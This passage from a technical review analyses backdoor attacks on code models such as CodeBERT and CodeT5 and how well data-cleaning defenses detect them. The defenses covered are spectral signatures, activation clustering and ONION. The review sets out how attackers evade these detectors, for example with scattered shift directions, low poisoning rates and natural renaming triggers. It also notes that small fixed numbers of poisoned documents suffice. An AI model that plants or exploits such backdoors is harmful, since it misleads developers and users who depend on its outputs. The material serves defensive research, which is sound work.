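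The failure at low poisoning rates also happens in practice. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that the method removed a single-pixel backdoor from an image classifier when there were at least 512 poisoned images, but failed with 64 to 256. An attacker needed only 125 to reach a success rate of 63 percent. The paper's remedy is to estimate the mean and covariance of the clean data with statistics that tolerate some contamination, then rescale the data so that clean examples vary equally in every direction. In the two-axis example, this halves every distance along the first axis. The clean variance is then 1 on both axes, and even the 1.50 in the second row stands out.

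The clean covariance is difficult to estimate. Hayase and colleagues had only 5,000 examples per label for image representations with 4,096 dimensions, so they first had to reduce the number of dimensions. Even when they kept only 60, the method could fail completely.

### When the shifts point in different directions

An attacker can also evade the algorithm by shifting poisoned examples in more than one direction. The algorithm solved the earlier case, in which 5 percent of the examples were poisoned with a shift of 10. Adding a third axis, along which clean functions also have a variance of 1, lets the attacker move half of the poisoned examples along the second axis and half along the third. The largest variance in the plane of those two axes is then 3.5. This is less than the variance of 4 along the first axis, so the top direction is the first axis and the algorithm misses both halves.

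Hayase and colleagues tested an attack of this kind on images. When every poisoned image had the same altered pixel, the original method removed 94 percent of them at a poisoning rate of 10 percent of the target label. When half had one pixel altered and half had a different one, the method missed most of them, and the backdoor still worked 91 percent of the time.

In the extreme case, every poisoned example moves in its own random direction. In a representation with 500 dimensions, shifts of 10 in 5 percent of the examples add a total variance of 5, or just 0.01 per direction. Using more vectors wouldn't help, because the shifts have no common direction. The defender could instead measure each example's overall distance from the centre, but when Tran and colleagues compared images by the length of their representations, the poisoned and clean ones overlapped substantially.

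A victim's model probably couldn't learn a trigger this scattered. Real triggers therefore probably lie somewhere between a single direction and complete scatter, and only experiments can show where.

### Grammar triggers in the 2020 tests

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi tested the method on seq2seq and code2seq. Both models have an encoder, which turns the program into vectors, and a decoder, which produces the method name word by word. The researchers tried two main kinds of representation, the encoder's output and the decoder's context vectors. The decoder computes a context vector for each output word as a weighted average of the encoder's vectors, with more weight on the parts of the program that matter for that word. A function has several context vectors, and its score is that of the most extreme one.

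The table shows their results for grammar triggers with a static target. The defense used ten singular vectors and removed 1.5 times as many examples as were poisoned. "Success" is the attack success rate after retraining. All figures are percentages.

| Model and language | Poisoning rate | Recall, encoder output | Success | Recall, context vectors | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq, Java | 1 | 3.9 | 97.6 | 0 | 98.0 |
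| seq2seq, Java | 5 | 99.9 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| seq2seq, Python | 1 | 99.8 | 0 | 35.7 | 93.5 |
| seq2seq, Python | 5 | 100 | 0 | 99.9 | 0 |
| code2seq, Java | 1 | 0 | 93.9 | 34.2 | 92.8 |
| code2seq, Java | 5 | 6.0 | 97.9 | 96.0 | 31.6 |
| code2seq, Python | 1 | 0.5 | 75.9 | 83.8 | 0.04 |
| code2seq, Python | 5 | 4.5 | 98.6 | 97.2 | 0.02 |

At a poisoning rate of 5 percent, recall was at least 96 percent in every case with the better of the two representations. So varying the text of the dead code doesn't scatter the representations much, which fits the idea that the model responds to the structure the samples share.

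For code2seq, the results depend heavily on the choice of representation. Its encoder output is a plain average over many paths through the syntax tree, so the few paths that pass through the dead code hardly affect it. On Java at 5 percent, the method caught 6.0 percent of the poison with this average, slightly less than random removal would, and 96.0 percent with context vectors. For seq2seq at 1 percent, the encoder output was better. A defender who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can't measure recall, and so can't tell which representation is working. Running the method on both and removing everything that either one flags would be a reasonable precaution, though it would also remove more clean data.

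Averaging also hurts detection with dynamic targets, where the attacker wants the model to put the word "new" in front of the usual name. For seq2seq on Java at a poisoning rate of 10 percent, scoring each context vector separately gave a recall of 93.7 percent for the grammar trigger, but averaging a function's context vectors first reduced it to 3.8 percent. The trigger adds only one word to the output, so perhaps only one context vector in each function carries a strong trace of the trigger.

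The main exception is seq2seq on Java at 1 percent, where the method found 3.9 percent of the grammar triggers but 99.6 percent of the fixed ones. The two-axis example suggests that varying the dead code may shrink the shift the examples share, and at 1 percent that shift has to be more than twice as large as at 5 percent to add the same variance. But the method found 99.8 percent of the grammar triggers in Python at the same rate, so this can't be the full explanation.

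Using more than one vector often helped. In several tests with context vectors, recall was low with one vector and rose sharply with more, especially at low poisoning rates. But recall didn't rise steadily as the number of vectors increased. Using ten vectors was a compromise between performance and computing time.

High recall didn't always remove the backdoor. For code2seq, the attack still succeeded 31.6 percent of the time in Java after 96.0 percent recall, but almost never in Python after 83.8 percent recall. The number of poisoned examples remaining may explain this. About 1,030 of roughly 25,800 remained in the Java training set, and about 670 of roughly 4,100 in the Python one. With the fixed trigger in Java at 5 percent, about 800 remained and the attack succeeded 2.2 percent of the time. These older models seem to need roughly a thousand examples to learn the backdoor well. CodeT5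 learned one from 20 examples in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, so the same recall would probably protect a newer model less.

Removing so much data reduced accuracy only slightly at low poisoning rates. With static targets, the retrained models scored within 1.3 points of models trained on clean data, on a 0-to-100 scale measuring the overlap between predicted and true names. The loss was larger at a poisoning rate of 10 percent, when the defender removed 15 percent of the Python data. The seq2seq model scored between 23.4 and 24.9, compared with 26.7 for the model trained on clean data.

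### AFRAIDOOR against the same defense

Yang and colleagues tested the method on all three kinds of trigger at a poisoning rate of 5 percent. They used the output of CodeBERT's encoder as the representation and scored the examples with one, two or three singular vectors. The table shows recall, in percent, when the defender removes exactly as many examples as the attacker poisoned.

| Task | Vectors | AFRAIDOOR | Fixed | Grammar |
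|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising functions | 1 | 1.16 | 94.47 | 94.96 |
| | 2 | 1.84 | 94.89 | 94.76 |
| | 3 | 1.32 | 94.96 | 94.24 |
| | Average | 1.42 | 94.71 | 94.97 |
| Predicting names | 1 | 29.26 | 85.21 | 41.07 |
| | 2 | 24.66 | 92.37 | 90.76 |
| | 3 | 35.52 | 90.44 | 91.70 |
| | Average | 29.81 | 89.34 | 74.51 |

The average detection rates for dead code lie between 74.5 and 95 percent, far above AFRAIDOOR's 1.42 and 29.81 percent. The lowest, 74.51 percent for grammar triggers in name prediction, isn't typical of any setting. One vector finds 41 percent of these triggers, and two find 91 percent. The same thing happened in the case above with a shift of 6, where the trigger's direction came second.

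When the defender removes 1.5 times as many examples as the attacker poisoned, the averages rise to 6.87 and 36.80 percent for AFRAIDOOR and to between 79 and 99.7 percent for dead code. These figures are recall, although the printed formula implies precision.

The figures only partly support Yang and colleagues' claim that AFRAIDOOR's examples don't cluster. If the poisoned examples were spread out like ordinary functions, removing the top 5 percent would catch about 5 percent of them. In name prediction it catches 30 percent, so the examples share a direction to some extent. In summarisation it catches only 1.4 percent, which suggests that the poisoned functions are closer to the middle than ordinary functions are. Poisoned examples can be hard to find when they cluster near the middle, as well as when they are scattered.

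With one vector in summarisation, recall of AFRAIDOOR's poisoned examples rises from 1.16 to 15.4 percent when the defender removes the 7.5 percent of examples with the highest scores instead of the top 5 percent. About 28 percent of the additional examples removed must therefore be poisoned, compared with 5 percent of the whole dataset. Many of AFRAIDOOR's examples have similar scores, just below the first cut-off. Their scores don't cluster this way with two or three vectors, where recall at the larger removal ratio is under 3 percent.

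Since all the new names are chosen for the same target, the victim's model may be reusing its features for ordinary data-loading functions. The poisoned functions would then shift in the same direction, but clean functions would also vary a great deal along it. If so, a defender with different settings or a different representation might find them. Le and colleagues, using other settings, found AFRAIDOOR easier to stop than dead code at poisoning rates of 5 and 10 percent.

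### Success after the defense

Yang and colleagues then measured how often each attack succeeded against the defense. They removed suspicious examples from the training data, retrained the victim models, and applied the detector to the triggered test inputs, counting every input it blocked as a failed attack. Averaged over three victim models, AFRAIDOOR's success rate fell from 95.94 to 92.98 percent in summarisation and from 97.77 to 77.05 percent in name prediction. Over both tasks, the success rate of the fixed trigger fell from 100 to 10.47 percent and that of the grammar trigger from 100 to 12.06 percent.

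These averages are correct, but the table of individual results gives 86.86 percent for AFRAIDOOR on PLBART in name prediction, which should be 76.86 to match the printed drop and the average.

In name prediction, the success rates for dead code are nearly the same across models. With the fixed trigger, the rate is 12.76 percent for both CodeBERT and CodeT5, and 12.62 percent for PLBART. With the grammar trigger, it is 14.49 percent for both PLBART and CodeT5, and 14.25 percent for CodeBERT. Separately trained models with different designs are unlikely to agree this closely by chance. Most likely, the detector let through the same 12.8 percent of inputs each time with the fixed trigger, or 14.5 percent with the grammar trigger, and nearly all of them triggered the backdoor.

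In that case, the retrained models still had their backdoors, and most of the protection came from blocking inputs. This is plausible, since even 99 percent recall leaves 150 of the 15,000 poisoned functions in the training data. The comparison would still show that the detector recognises inputs with dead-code triggers much better than inputs with AFRAIDOOR triggers. But it wouldn't show that cleaning the training data removes a dead-code backdoor from these models, and a developer who cleaned the data without filtering inputs might get hardly any protection.

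### Fewer poisoned examples

Yang and colleagues also tried lower poisoning rates. The table shows recall, in percent, when the defender removes 1.5 times as many examples as the attacker poisoned.

| Task | Trigger | 0.5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising functions | AFRAIDOOR | 0.00 | 3.20 | 20.62 |
| | Fixed | 92.19 | 88.00 | 93.83 |
| | Grammar | 0.00 | 92.74 | 92.37 |
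| Predicting names | AFRAIDOOR | 1.56 | 0.80 | 27.63 |
| | Fixed | 47.97 | 88.00 | 92.85 |
| | Grammar | 0.00 | 21.77 | 91.20 |

At a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent, the method found none of the grammar triggers in either task, so AFRAIDOOR had no advantage over them. In summarisation, recall for grammar triggers rose from 0 to 93 percent when the poisoning rate doubled to 1 percent. The two-axis example has the same kind of threshold, with recall dropping to chance or below once the trigger's direction is no longer among those the defender checks. Recall for the fixed trigger falls less at the lower poisoning rate, probably because identical dead code produces a larger shared shift.

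Almost all of the recall figures at 0.5 and 1 percent, including those for the smaller removal ratio, are whole multiples of 1/64, 1/124 or 1/125, so the tests at these rates probably used only about 64 and 125 poisoned examples, in a dataset of around 12,500 rather than the full training set of 300,000. With so few examples, a difference of a few points isn't meaningful, but 0 of 64 and 59 of 64 clearly differ. The figures at 5 percent also differ somewhat from the earlier ones, and Yang and colleagues don't give the number of vectors for this table.

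In all of these tests, and in those by Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, the number of examples to remove depended on the true poisoning rate, which a real defender has to guess. Guessing too high discards more clean data and may catch more poison, but it helps little if the scores come from the wrong direction. In the two-axis example with 0.5 percent poisoned, a defender who assumed 5 percent would remove 7.5 percent of the dataset and still leave more than 90 percent of the poison.

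### Activation clustering

Another defense also uses a model's activations but looks for groups instead of a direction. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) take the last hidden layer's activations for all examples with the same label, reduce them to a few dimensions, and split the examples into two clusters with k-means. Clean data tends to split into halves of similar size. If an attacker has poisoned 5 percent of the examples, one cluster should contain about 5 percent of the data, nearly all of it poisoned. In tests on images and film reviews, the method separated more than 99 percent of the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

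The clustering defense failed on code. At a poisoning rate of 5 percent, Yang and colleagues got smaller clusters that held 36 to 48 percent of the data, and at most 12 percent of the examples in them were poisoned. A defender judging by cluster size would have concluded that the dataset was clean. The results were about as bad for fixed and grammar triggers as for AFRAIDOOR, so they are no evidence that renaming triggers are harder to detect.

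For the fixed trigger in summarisation, all the poisoned functions landed in the larger of the two clusters, along with more than half of the clean ones. The two-axis example shows how this can happen. With a shift of 6 at 5 percent, separating the poisoned examples from the rest would reduce the variance within clusters by 1.71, while cutting the clean functions in half along the first axis would reduce it by about 2.5. K-means would therefore choose the second split, which gives two clusters of nearly equal size. Yang and colleagues also gave k-means more ordinary variation to split, because they clustered the whole dataset at once instead of clustering each label separately, as Chen and colleagues had.

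## Why later tests of spectral signatures disagree

Yang and colleagues found that, at a poisoning rate of 5 percent, spectral signatures stop most dead-code attacks on code summarisers but barely affect AFRAIDOOR. Le and colleagues (*Signature in Code Backdoor Detection, how far are we?*) tested the same kinds of trigger at the same rate and got the opposite ranking. With the usual settings, spectral signatures stopped every AFRAIDOOR attack, while 98 to 100 percent of the dead-code attacks succeeded.

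Both teams used CodeBERT and Python functions from CodeSearchNet, and both chose a sentence about loading data from the disk as the target output. Bowen Xu is an author of both papers. The disagreement therefore probably comes from the details of the defense or how each team measured it.

### 252 settings

Le and colleagues suspected that researchers had copied settings from work on images without checking whether those settings suit code. They varied the number of singular vectors (1, 2, 3, 10, 15, 20 or 50), the model that supplies the representations (CodeBERT or CodeT5), and the share of the dataset that the defender removes (10 or 15 percent). They tested the resulting 28 versions of the defense against three triggers at three poisoning rates, for a total of 252 combinations, and retrained a model after each removal.

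The table shows attack success rates under defense, in percent. The usual version uses ten vectors, as in Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's work. The best version is whichever one did most to stop each attack.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Usual version | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed | 5% | 98.25 | 28.07 |
| Fixed | 10% | 100 | 42.11 |
| Grammar | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Grammar | 5% | 100 | 4.29 |
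| Grammar | 10% | 100 | 99.02 |
| Renaming (AFRAIDOOR) | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Renaming (AFRAIDOOR) | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Renaming (AFRAIDOOR) | 10% | 38.95 | 13.68 |

Tuning makes a very large difference to the grammar trigger at 5 percent and almost none at 10 percent. AFRAIDOOR has the lowest success rate at both percentages, with or without tuning.

Le and colleagues report that the usual version is suboptimal in six of the nine cases, and that in those six the best version lowers the attack success rate by 41.67 points more on average. In one of the six, AFRAIDOOR at 1 percent, both versions stop every attack. The average over the other five is 50 points.

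Every attack fails at a 1 percent poisoning rate, which is odd because low rates helped the attacker in earlier tests. The share of examples removed may explain this. Le and colleagues say the usual version removes 1.5 times the poisoning rate, which would be 1.5 percent of the data here, but their grid of removal shares contains only 10 and 15 percent. In three cases the usual and best versions have the same results, including BLEU scores, which suggests that they are the same version and that the usual one also removed at least 10 percent. If so, at a 1 percent poisoning rate the defender removed at least ten times as many examples as the attacker had planted.

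### Dividing by different numbers

Yang and colleagues divide by all triggered inputs. One version of the paper by Le and colleagues gives the same formula, but another divides only by the triggered inputs that got past the filter. Yang and colleagues' figures for dead code in summarisation are between 8 and 11 percent. If nearly every input that got past their filter produced the target output, the second formula would turn these figures into roughly the 98 to 100 percent in the table.

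Le and colleagues probably divided by a fixed set of triggered inputs in each case, rather than by the number that the filter let through. For the fixed trigger at 5 percent, 98.25 and 28.07 percent correspond to 56 and 16 out of 57. For AFRAIDOOR at 10 percent, 38.95 and 13.68 percent correspond to 37 and 13 out of 95. Two versions of a filter would rarely let exactly the same number of inputs through. The main results are also the same in both versions of the paper, although the formula differs. Only the original counts could confirm this inference, because the percentages are rounded.

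The choice of denominator can't explain the disagreement over AFRAIDOOR. In Yang and colleagues' summarisation tests, over 90 percent of all triggered inputs got past the filter and produced the target output. Dividing by a smaller number would only raise that rate, yet Le and colleagues report zero.

Judging by the fractions, the tests were also probably small. The results at 5 percent poisoning fit 57 and 70 triggered inputs, and those at 10 percent fit about 100. Le and colleagues would get roughly these numbers by poisoning a test set of about a thousand functions at the same rate as the training data. At 1 percent, that would give only about ten triggered inputs, and no successes in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate as high as 26 percent. At 5 percent poisoning, no successes in about 60 attempts makes a true success rate above 5 percent unlikely, so chance in the choice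 of inputs can't account for the reversal.

Differences between training runs are harder to rule out. Le and colleagues used 1,260 GPU hours for 252 settings, or five GPU hours each, which was probably enough for one training run per setting. When the remaining poison is barely enough to implant a backdoor, the model might learn it in one run but not in another.

Le and colleagues also ran a small test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer language model for code. The reported percentages are consistent with a test of only eight inputs. If so, a single input changes the result by 12.5 points. The test is too small to show whether the findings carry over to newer models, and Le and colleagues leave a full study of larger models to future work.

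### Vectors, representations and removal

Le and colleagues describe ten vectors as the setting used in the AFRAIDOOR tests, but Yang and colleagues report results for one, two and three. The difference matters at a poisoning rate of 5 percent, where Le and colleagues got their better results with few vectors. With three, the attacks' success rate averaged 57.64 percent using CodeBERT's representations and 38.62 percent using CodeT5's. At 1 percent the pattern was reversed, and versions with fewer than ten vectors mostly left the success rate at 100 percent, while most versions with 15 or more reduced it to zero. This fits the method's theory, since the trigger's direction ranks lower when the attacker poisons fewer examples.

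The number of vectors therefore probably explains much of the disagreement about dead code. With the best settings at 5 percent, Le and colleagues' success rates of 28 percent for the fixed trigger and 4 percent for the grammar trigger are much closer to the 8 and 10 percent that Yang and colleagues measured on CodeBERT.

It is harder to explain why AFRAIDOOR went from 96 percent in Yang and colleagues' test on CodeBERT to zero. Yang and colleagues never tried ten vectors, which might include a direction that the renamed functions share. They also took all their representations from CodeBERT. In Le and colleagues' tests, CodeT5's representations worked better against AFRAIDOOR, with success rates 25.7 points lower on average, while CodeBERT's were about 30 points better against dead code.

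The share of examples removed may matter even more. At a poisoning rate of 5 percent, Le and colleagues removed two or three times as many examples as the attacker had poisoned, while Yang and colleagues removed at most 1.5 times as many. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, many of the examples poisoned by AFRAIDOOR fell just below the cut-off for removal, so removing more data might have caught them.

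How each team turned CodeBERT's output into a representation could also favour one trigger over another. Yang and colleagues used the output for all 256 token positions. Le and colleagues appear to have used one 768-dimensional vector per function, since they compare the number of vectors with the dimension of CodeBERT's embeddings. If that vector is an average over all tokens, renamed identifiers scattered through a function should shift it more than a single dead statement would. In code2seq, averaging did hide dead code from the defender.

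Differences in training data are a less likely cause. Both papers report a BLEU score of 17.50 for CodeBERT trained on clean data, so their datasets are probably very similar, unless Le and colleagues reused the earlier figure.

These explanations are all inferences. Testing them would require running both teams' settings on the same poisoned dataset and changing one setting at a time.

### Harder to find or harder to learn

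A low success rate after the defense doesn't necessarily mean that the detector found the trigger easily. Le and colleagues report how much of the remaining data was clean when 5 percent of the dataset was poisoned and the defense removed 15 percent. Recall can be calculated from that figure. With AFRAIDOOR, for example, 0.33 percent of the remaining 85 percent was poisoned. That is 0.28 percent of the original dataset, so the defender missed about 5.6 percent of the poison.

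| Trigger | Clean share of remaining data | Recall implied | Success under defense, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 99.83% | 97.1% | 28.07% |
| Grammar | 99.69% | 94.7% | 4.29% |
| Renaming (AFRAIDOOR) | 99.67% | 94.4% | 0% |

The defender found a slightly smaller share of AFRAIDOOR's poisoned examples than of the other attacks', yet AFRAIDOOR was the attack that failed completely. Le and colleagues conclude that a renaming trigger is harder to implant when so few poisoned examples remain. This is plausible, because a fixed trigger is the same statement every time, while a model has to learn a looser pattern from renamed variables.

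With tuned settings, the two teams disagree less about which triggers are easier to detect than their success rates suggest. They still disagree about how detectable the triggers are. Recall of 94 percent for AFRAIDOOR is far above the 2 to 15 percent that Yang and colleagues found in summarisation when they removed 1.5 times as many examples as were poisoned.

Le and colleagues also looked at which AFRAIDOOR examples the detector missed. With CodeBERT's representations at 5 percent, the missed functions in their sample averaged 164 tokens and the detected ones 126. With CodeT5's, the missed functions were shorter, averaging 44 tokens against 59 for the detected ones, and contained about half as many trigger insertions. This fits the expectation that fewer new names should produce a smaller shift. The missed functions may have been longer with CodeBERT because the ordinary features of long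 functions affect its representations more than the trigger does.

### STAB's results

*Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation*, which introduced the STAB attack, gives another set of results at a 5 percent poisoning rate. The victim model was CodeT5, and the figures are averages over surrogates trained on different collections of code. The table shows the range of recall across the three collections used to train the victim models.

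| Trigger | Recall, predicting names | Recall, summarising functions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 32.5–38.9% | 15.8–21.7% |
| Grammar | 28.9–34.7% | 12.3–17.9% |
| AFRAIDOOR | 8.3–11.2% | 2.5–4.2% |
| STAB | 3.7–5.1% | 1.2–2.2% |

The ranking agrees with that of Yang and colleagues, but the detection rates differ. On CodeSearchNet summaries, spectral signatures caught 18 percent of the fixed triggers in the STAB paper's test, compared with about 95 percent or more in Yang and colleagues' test.

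The STAB paper also reports F1 scores, which combine recall and precision. Working backwards from these scores suggests that the defender removed between 9 and 12 percent of the data. Removing that much at random would catch about 10 percent of the poison. The detector therefore did no better than chance against AFRAIDOOR, did worse than chance against STAB, and caught only 1.3 to 3.3 times as much poison as chance against the fixed trigger.

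A detector this weak may have been badly configured. STAB mentions using several singular vectors but doesn't give the number, and Le and colleagues' results show how much the number matters. The consistent ranking is still some evidence that renaming is harder to detect, though a well-configured detector might narrow the gap, as it did in Le and colleagues' tests.

These results don't show whether AFRAIDOOR is more dangerous after the defense, because the STAB paper measured attack success under defense only with a different detector, the one by Sun and colleagues. With at most 39 percent of the fixed triggers removed, more than 3 percent of the training data would still be poisoned. A backdoor would almost certainly survive at that rate, so in this setup the dead-code attacks would probably have succeeded too.

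### Why recall is a poor guide

Suppose the attacker has poisoned a share p of the data, and the defender removes a share q and achieves recall r. The poisoned share of the remaining data is

p(1 − r) / (1 − q)

Defenses with very different recall can leave the same proportion of poison in the data used for retraining. If 10 percent of a dataset is poisoned and a defender removes 10 percent of the data with a recall of 90 percent, 1.1 percent of the remaining data is poisoned. The proportion is the same if 1 percent of the dataset is poisoned and the defender removes 10 percent of the data without catching any poison. In the tests by Le and colleagues, a poisoning rate of 1 percent was enough for every attack to succeed every time.

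They therefore prefer to measure the share of the remaining data that is clean, which they call the negative predictive value. Unlike recall, it accounts for the original poisoning rate. Over all settings, it predicted the defense's success much better than recall did.

Le and colleagues' results for individual poisoning rates are puzzling. Once the poisoning rate and the removal share are fixed, the formula ranks settings in the same order as recall. Even when the two removal shares are mixed, the rankings can differ only between settings whose amounts of missed poison are within about 6 percent of each other. The two measures should therefore be about equally good predictors at any one poisoning rate. At 1 percent they are, with rank correlations of 0.86 for recall and 0.87 for the clean share. But Le and colleagues report −0.05 and 0.57 at 5 percent, and 0.01 and 0.57 at 10 percent. It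 is hard to see how the same set of flagged examples could produce such large differences, so they may have calculated the two measures on different data.

The clean share is a sensible measure for comparing experiments with different poisoning rates. It is less useful for cleaning a single dataset, where the poisoning rate is fixed. Like recall, it can't be calculated without knowing which examples are poisoned.

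### Choosing settings without knowing the rate

Le and colleagues found the best version for each attack by trying all 28 and measuring how often the attack still succeeded. A real defender can't do this without examples of the trigger. Picking the best of 28 results also makes the defense look somewhat better than it is, especially when each result comes from a few dozen inputs and probably one training run.

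A defender could still follow the general pattern of using many vectors for low poisoning rates and few for high ones. But a wrong guess can make the defense fail, since three vectors mostly failed at a 1 percent poisoning rate, and ten failed almost completely against dead code at 5 percent.

Le and colleagues propose estimating whether the rate is high or low from the model's performance. If the defender takes the test data from the same poisoned collection, some test examples will contain the trigger and have the target output as their label. The backdoored model gets these exactly right, so its score rises. For the grammar trigger, CodeBERT's BLEU score on poisoned test data was:

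| Poisoning rate | BLEU | Gain over the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.00 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 21.51 | 4.01 |
| 10% | 25.55 | 8.05 |

These gains come from averaging. If 5 percent of the test examples score 100 and the other 95 percent score about 17.25, the average is 21.4. A defender whose model scores much higher than published results for the same task should therefore suspect a high poisoning rate and use few vectors. Without such a gain, Le and colleagues suggest assuming a low rate and using many vectors.

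The test works only if a reliable published score exists for the same data. It also can't distinguish a dataset with 1 percent poison from a clean one, because a difference of half a BLEU point is within the ordinary variation between setups. Yang and colleagues' scores were 0.78 points lower on average because they used smaller training batches. A separate, trusted test set would show no gain, since it contains no poison.

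The defender could get the same information more directly by counting repeated descriptions, which would also give an estimate of the poisoning rate. If the attacker varied the target output enough to prevent this, the model would be less likely to reproduce it exactly, and the gain in BLEU would probably shrink.

A defender who can't estimate the poisoning rate could run the method twice, once with two or three vectors and once with 15 or more, and remove everything that either run flags. If each run flags 15 percent of the data, the larger removal share, this would discard up to 30 percent. That loss might be acceptable, since removing 15 percent or less changed the BLEU score on clean code by about one point at most in Le and colleagues' main results. The settings they tested don't include this combination, so its effect on the attacks is unknown.

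Another option is to leave the training data alone and intervene when the model is used. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) presents such a defense for models that write Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. In tests on Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the average attack success rate without the defense rose from 45.5 to 97.0 percent as the poisoning rate increased from 1 to 10 percent. The defense kept attack success below 5 percent even at the highest poisoning rate, and the defender didn't have to guess that rate.

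### When the number of poisoned examples stays the same

Poisoning rates of 1 to 10 percent may be much higher than an attacker needs. Lee and colleagues developed a method for choosing which examples to poison. At very low rates, it beats other selection methods for five kinds of trigger and three code tasks, and its advantage grows as the rate falls. An attacker has reason to keep the rate low, since each extra poisoned example takes effort and gives the defender more to find.

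Larger datasets may not require more poison either. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

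Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success rate, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

If this also holds for code models, spectral signatures become less useful as datasets grow. In the theorem of Tran and colleagues, the shift needed to guarantee detection grows as the poisoning rate falls. An attacker who plants 250 examples poisons 2.5 percent of a dataset of 10,000 but only 0.025 percent of a dataset of a million, where the guarantee requires a shift ten times as large. In CodeSearchNet's Java training set of 454,451 functions, 250 examples are about 0.055 percent. That is roughly a ninth of the lowest rate that Yang and colleagues tested, at which their detector missed every grammar trigger.

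A constant number of poisoned examples may not always be enough. Souly and colleagues tested a narrow range of simple behaviours and didn't check whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Further training on clean text weakened one of their backdoors. In code, Wang and colleagues' 20 poisoned functions worked much better in a training set of 300,000 than in one of 454,451, so dilution seems to matter, at least when the number of poisoned examples is near the minimum needed.

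*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports a weaker effect for backdoors meant to survive later training. When 0.1 percent of the pretraining data was poisoned, the trigger worked on 20 percent of prompts after that later training, counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. At rates of 0.01 and 0.0005 percent, it worked on at most 1.4 percent of prompts. The low-rate experiments used one training run per setting. They suggest that how many examples an attacker needs depends on what the backdoor has to do and how much training follows, so the 250 documents that were enough to produce gibberish are a poor estimate for a backdoor in a code model.

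## Naturalness defenses and triggers made of ordinary names

Defenses based on perplexity examine the program's text, so unlike spectral signatures they don't need a model trained on the poisoned data. They rely on the assumption that the trigger is less natural than the code around it. This is a fair assumption for dead code whose condition requires an impossible sine value, but it may be false for a variable renamed from "path" to "data".

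### Deleting one word at a time

The best-known defense of this kind comes from research on ordinary text. *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proposes deleting each word of an input in turn and checking whether the rest becomes more natural, meaning that its perplexity under GPT-2, a general language model, falls. GPT-2 gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If every word had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50.

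The suspicion score of word i is

f(i) = p(0) − p(i)

where p(0) is the perplexity of the whole text and p(i) is the perplexity without that word. A high score means that the text is much more natural without the word. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold, then passes the remaining text to the model.

One of the paper's examples is "I really love cf this 3D movie", in which "cf" is the trigger. The numbers in this table are invented, based on an assumed perplexity of 400 for the whole sentence.

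| Deleted word | Perplexity of the rest | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| really | 430 | −30 |
| love | 520 | −120 |
| cf | 120 | 280 |
| 3D | 370 | 30 |
| movie | 640 | −240 |

ONION would delete only "cf" with a threshold of 100, but with a threshold of zero it would also delete "3D", an ordinary but fairly rare word. Qi and colleagues set the threshold as low as they could without hurting the model's accuracy on clean text.

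In a test on film reviews with rare words as triggers, ONION deleted 76 percent of the trigger words, and the attack success rate fell from 100 to 38 percent. About 44 percent of the words it deleted from triggered reviews were harmless, but accuracy on clean reviews fell by only one point.

ONION was much less effective when the trigger was a whole sentence, such as "I watched this 3D movie", lowering the success rate by only 24 points on the same reviews and model. *RAP* (2021), which presents a rival defense, explains that a natural sentence hardly changes the perplexity of the text around it. When Qi and colleagues used ONION to clean the training data instead, the success rate fell by just 3 points for the sentence trigger, compared with 87 for rare words. ONION had deleted only some of the sentence's words, and the model learned the remaining words as the trigger.

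### Why a dead statement can score below zero

A grammar trigger resembles the sentence trigger because it is a complete, grammatical statement. Its tokens make each other more predictable. For example, an opening bracket makes a closing one likely, and a comparison makes a number likely. Deleting one token breaks these patterns and can make the code less natural, even if the whole statement is out of place. The following numbers, again invented, are for a function with a perplexity of 9.0.

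| Deleted part | Perplexity of the rest | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| The word "if" | 9.4 | −0.4 |
| The name of the mathematical function | 9.1 | −0.1 |
| A closing bracket | 9.6 | −0.6 |
| The whole dead statement | 8.2 | 0.8 |

ONION never tries the last row, because it deletes one token at a time.

Sun and colleagues found that in a real C function with a grammar trigger, every token of the trigger scored below zero, while some ordinary tokens, including "static" and "uint8_t", scored above zero. With a threshold of zero, ONION would have deleted those ordinary tokens and kept the entire trigger.

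They also ran ONION on 20 poisoned datasets, using the code model CodeLlama to calculate perplexity. In all 20, ONION flagged a larger share of the clean examples than of the poisoned ones. On a defect-detection dataset poisoned with the grammar trigger, it flagged 72 percent of the clean examples and 20 percent of the poisoned ones. This is odd, because a poisoned function contains ordinary tokens as well as the trigger, so ONION should flag something in it at least about as often as in a clean function. Perhaps the researchers counted a poisoned example as detected only if ONION flagged the trigger itself. In that case, the two percentages aren't comparable, and ONION isn't really worse than chance.

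### ONION against AFRAIDOOR

Yang and colleagues tested ONION on inputs to a deployed model, as its designers intended. They ranked the words in each triggered function by suspicion score and took the top n, where n is the number of words in the trigger. The table shows the percentage of these n words that belonged to the trigger. The researchers calculated perplexity with CodeGPT (a version of GPT-2 trained on code), with CodeBERT, and with the poisoned victim models.

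| Task | Trigger | CodeGPT | CodeBERT | Victim models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising functions | AFRAIDOOR | 13.22 | 21.56 | 19.22 |
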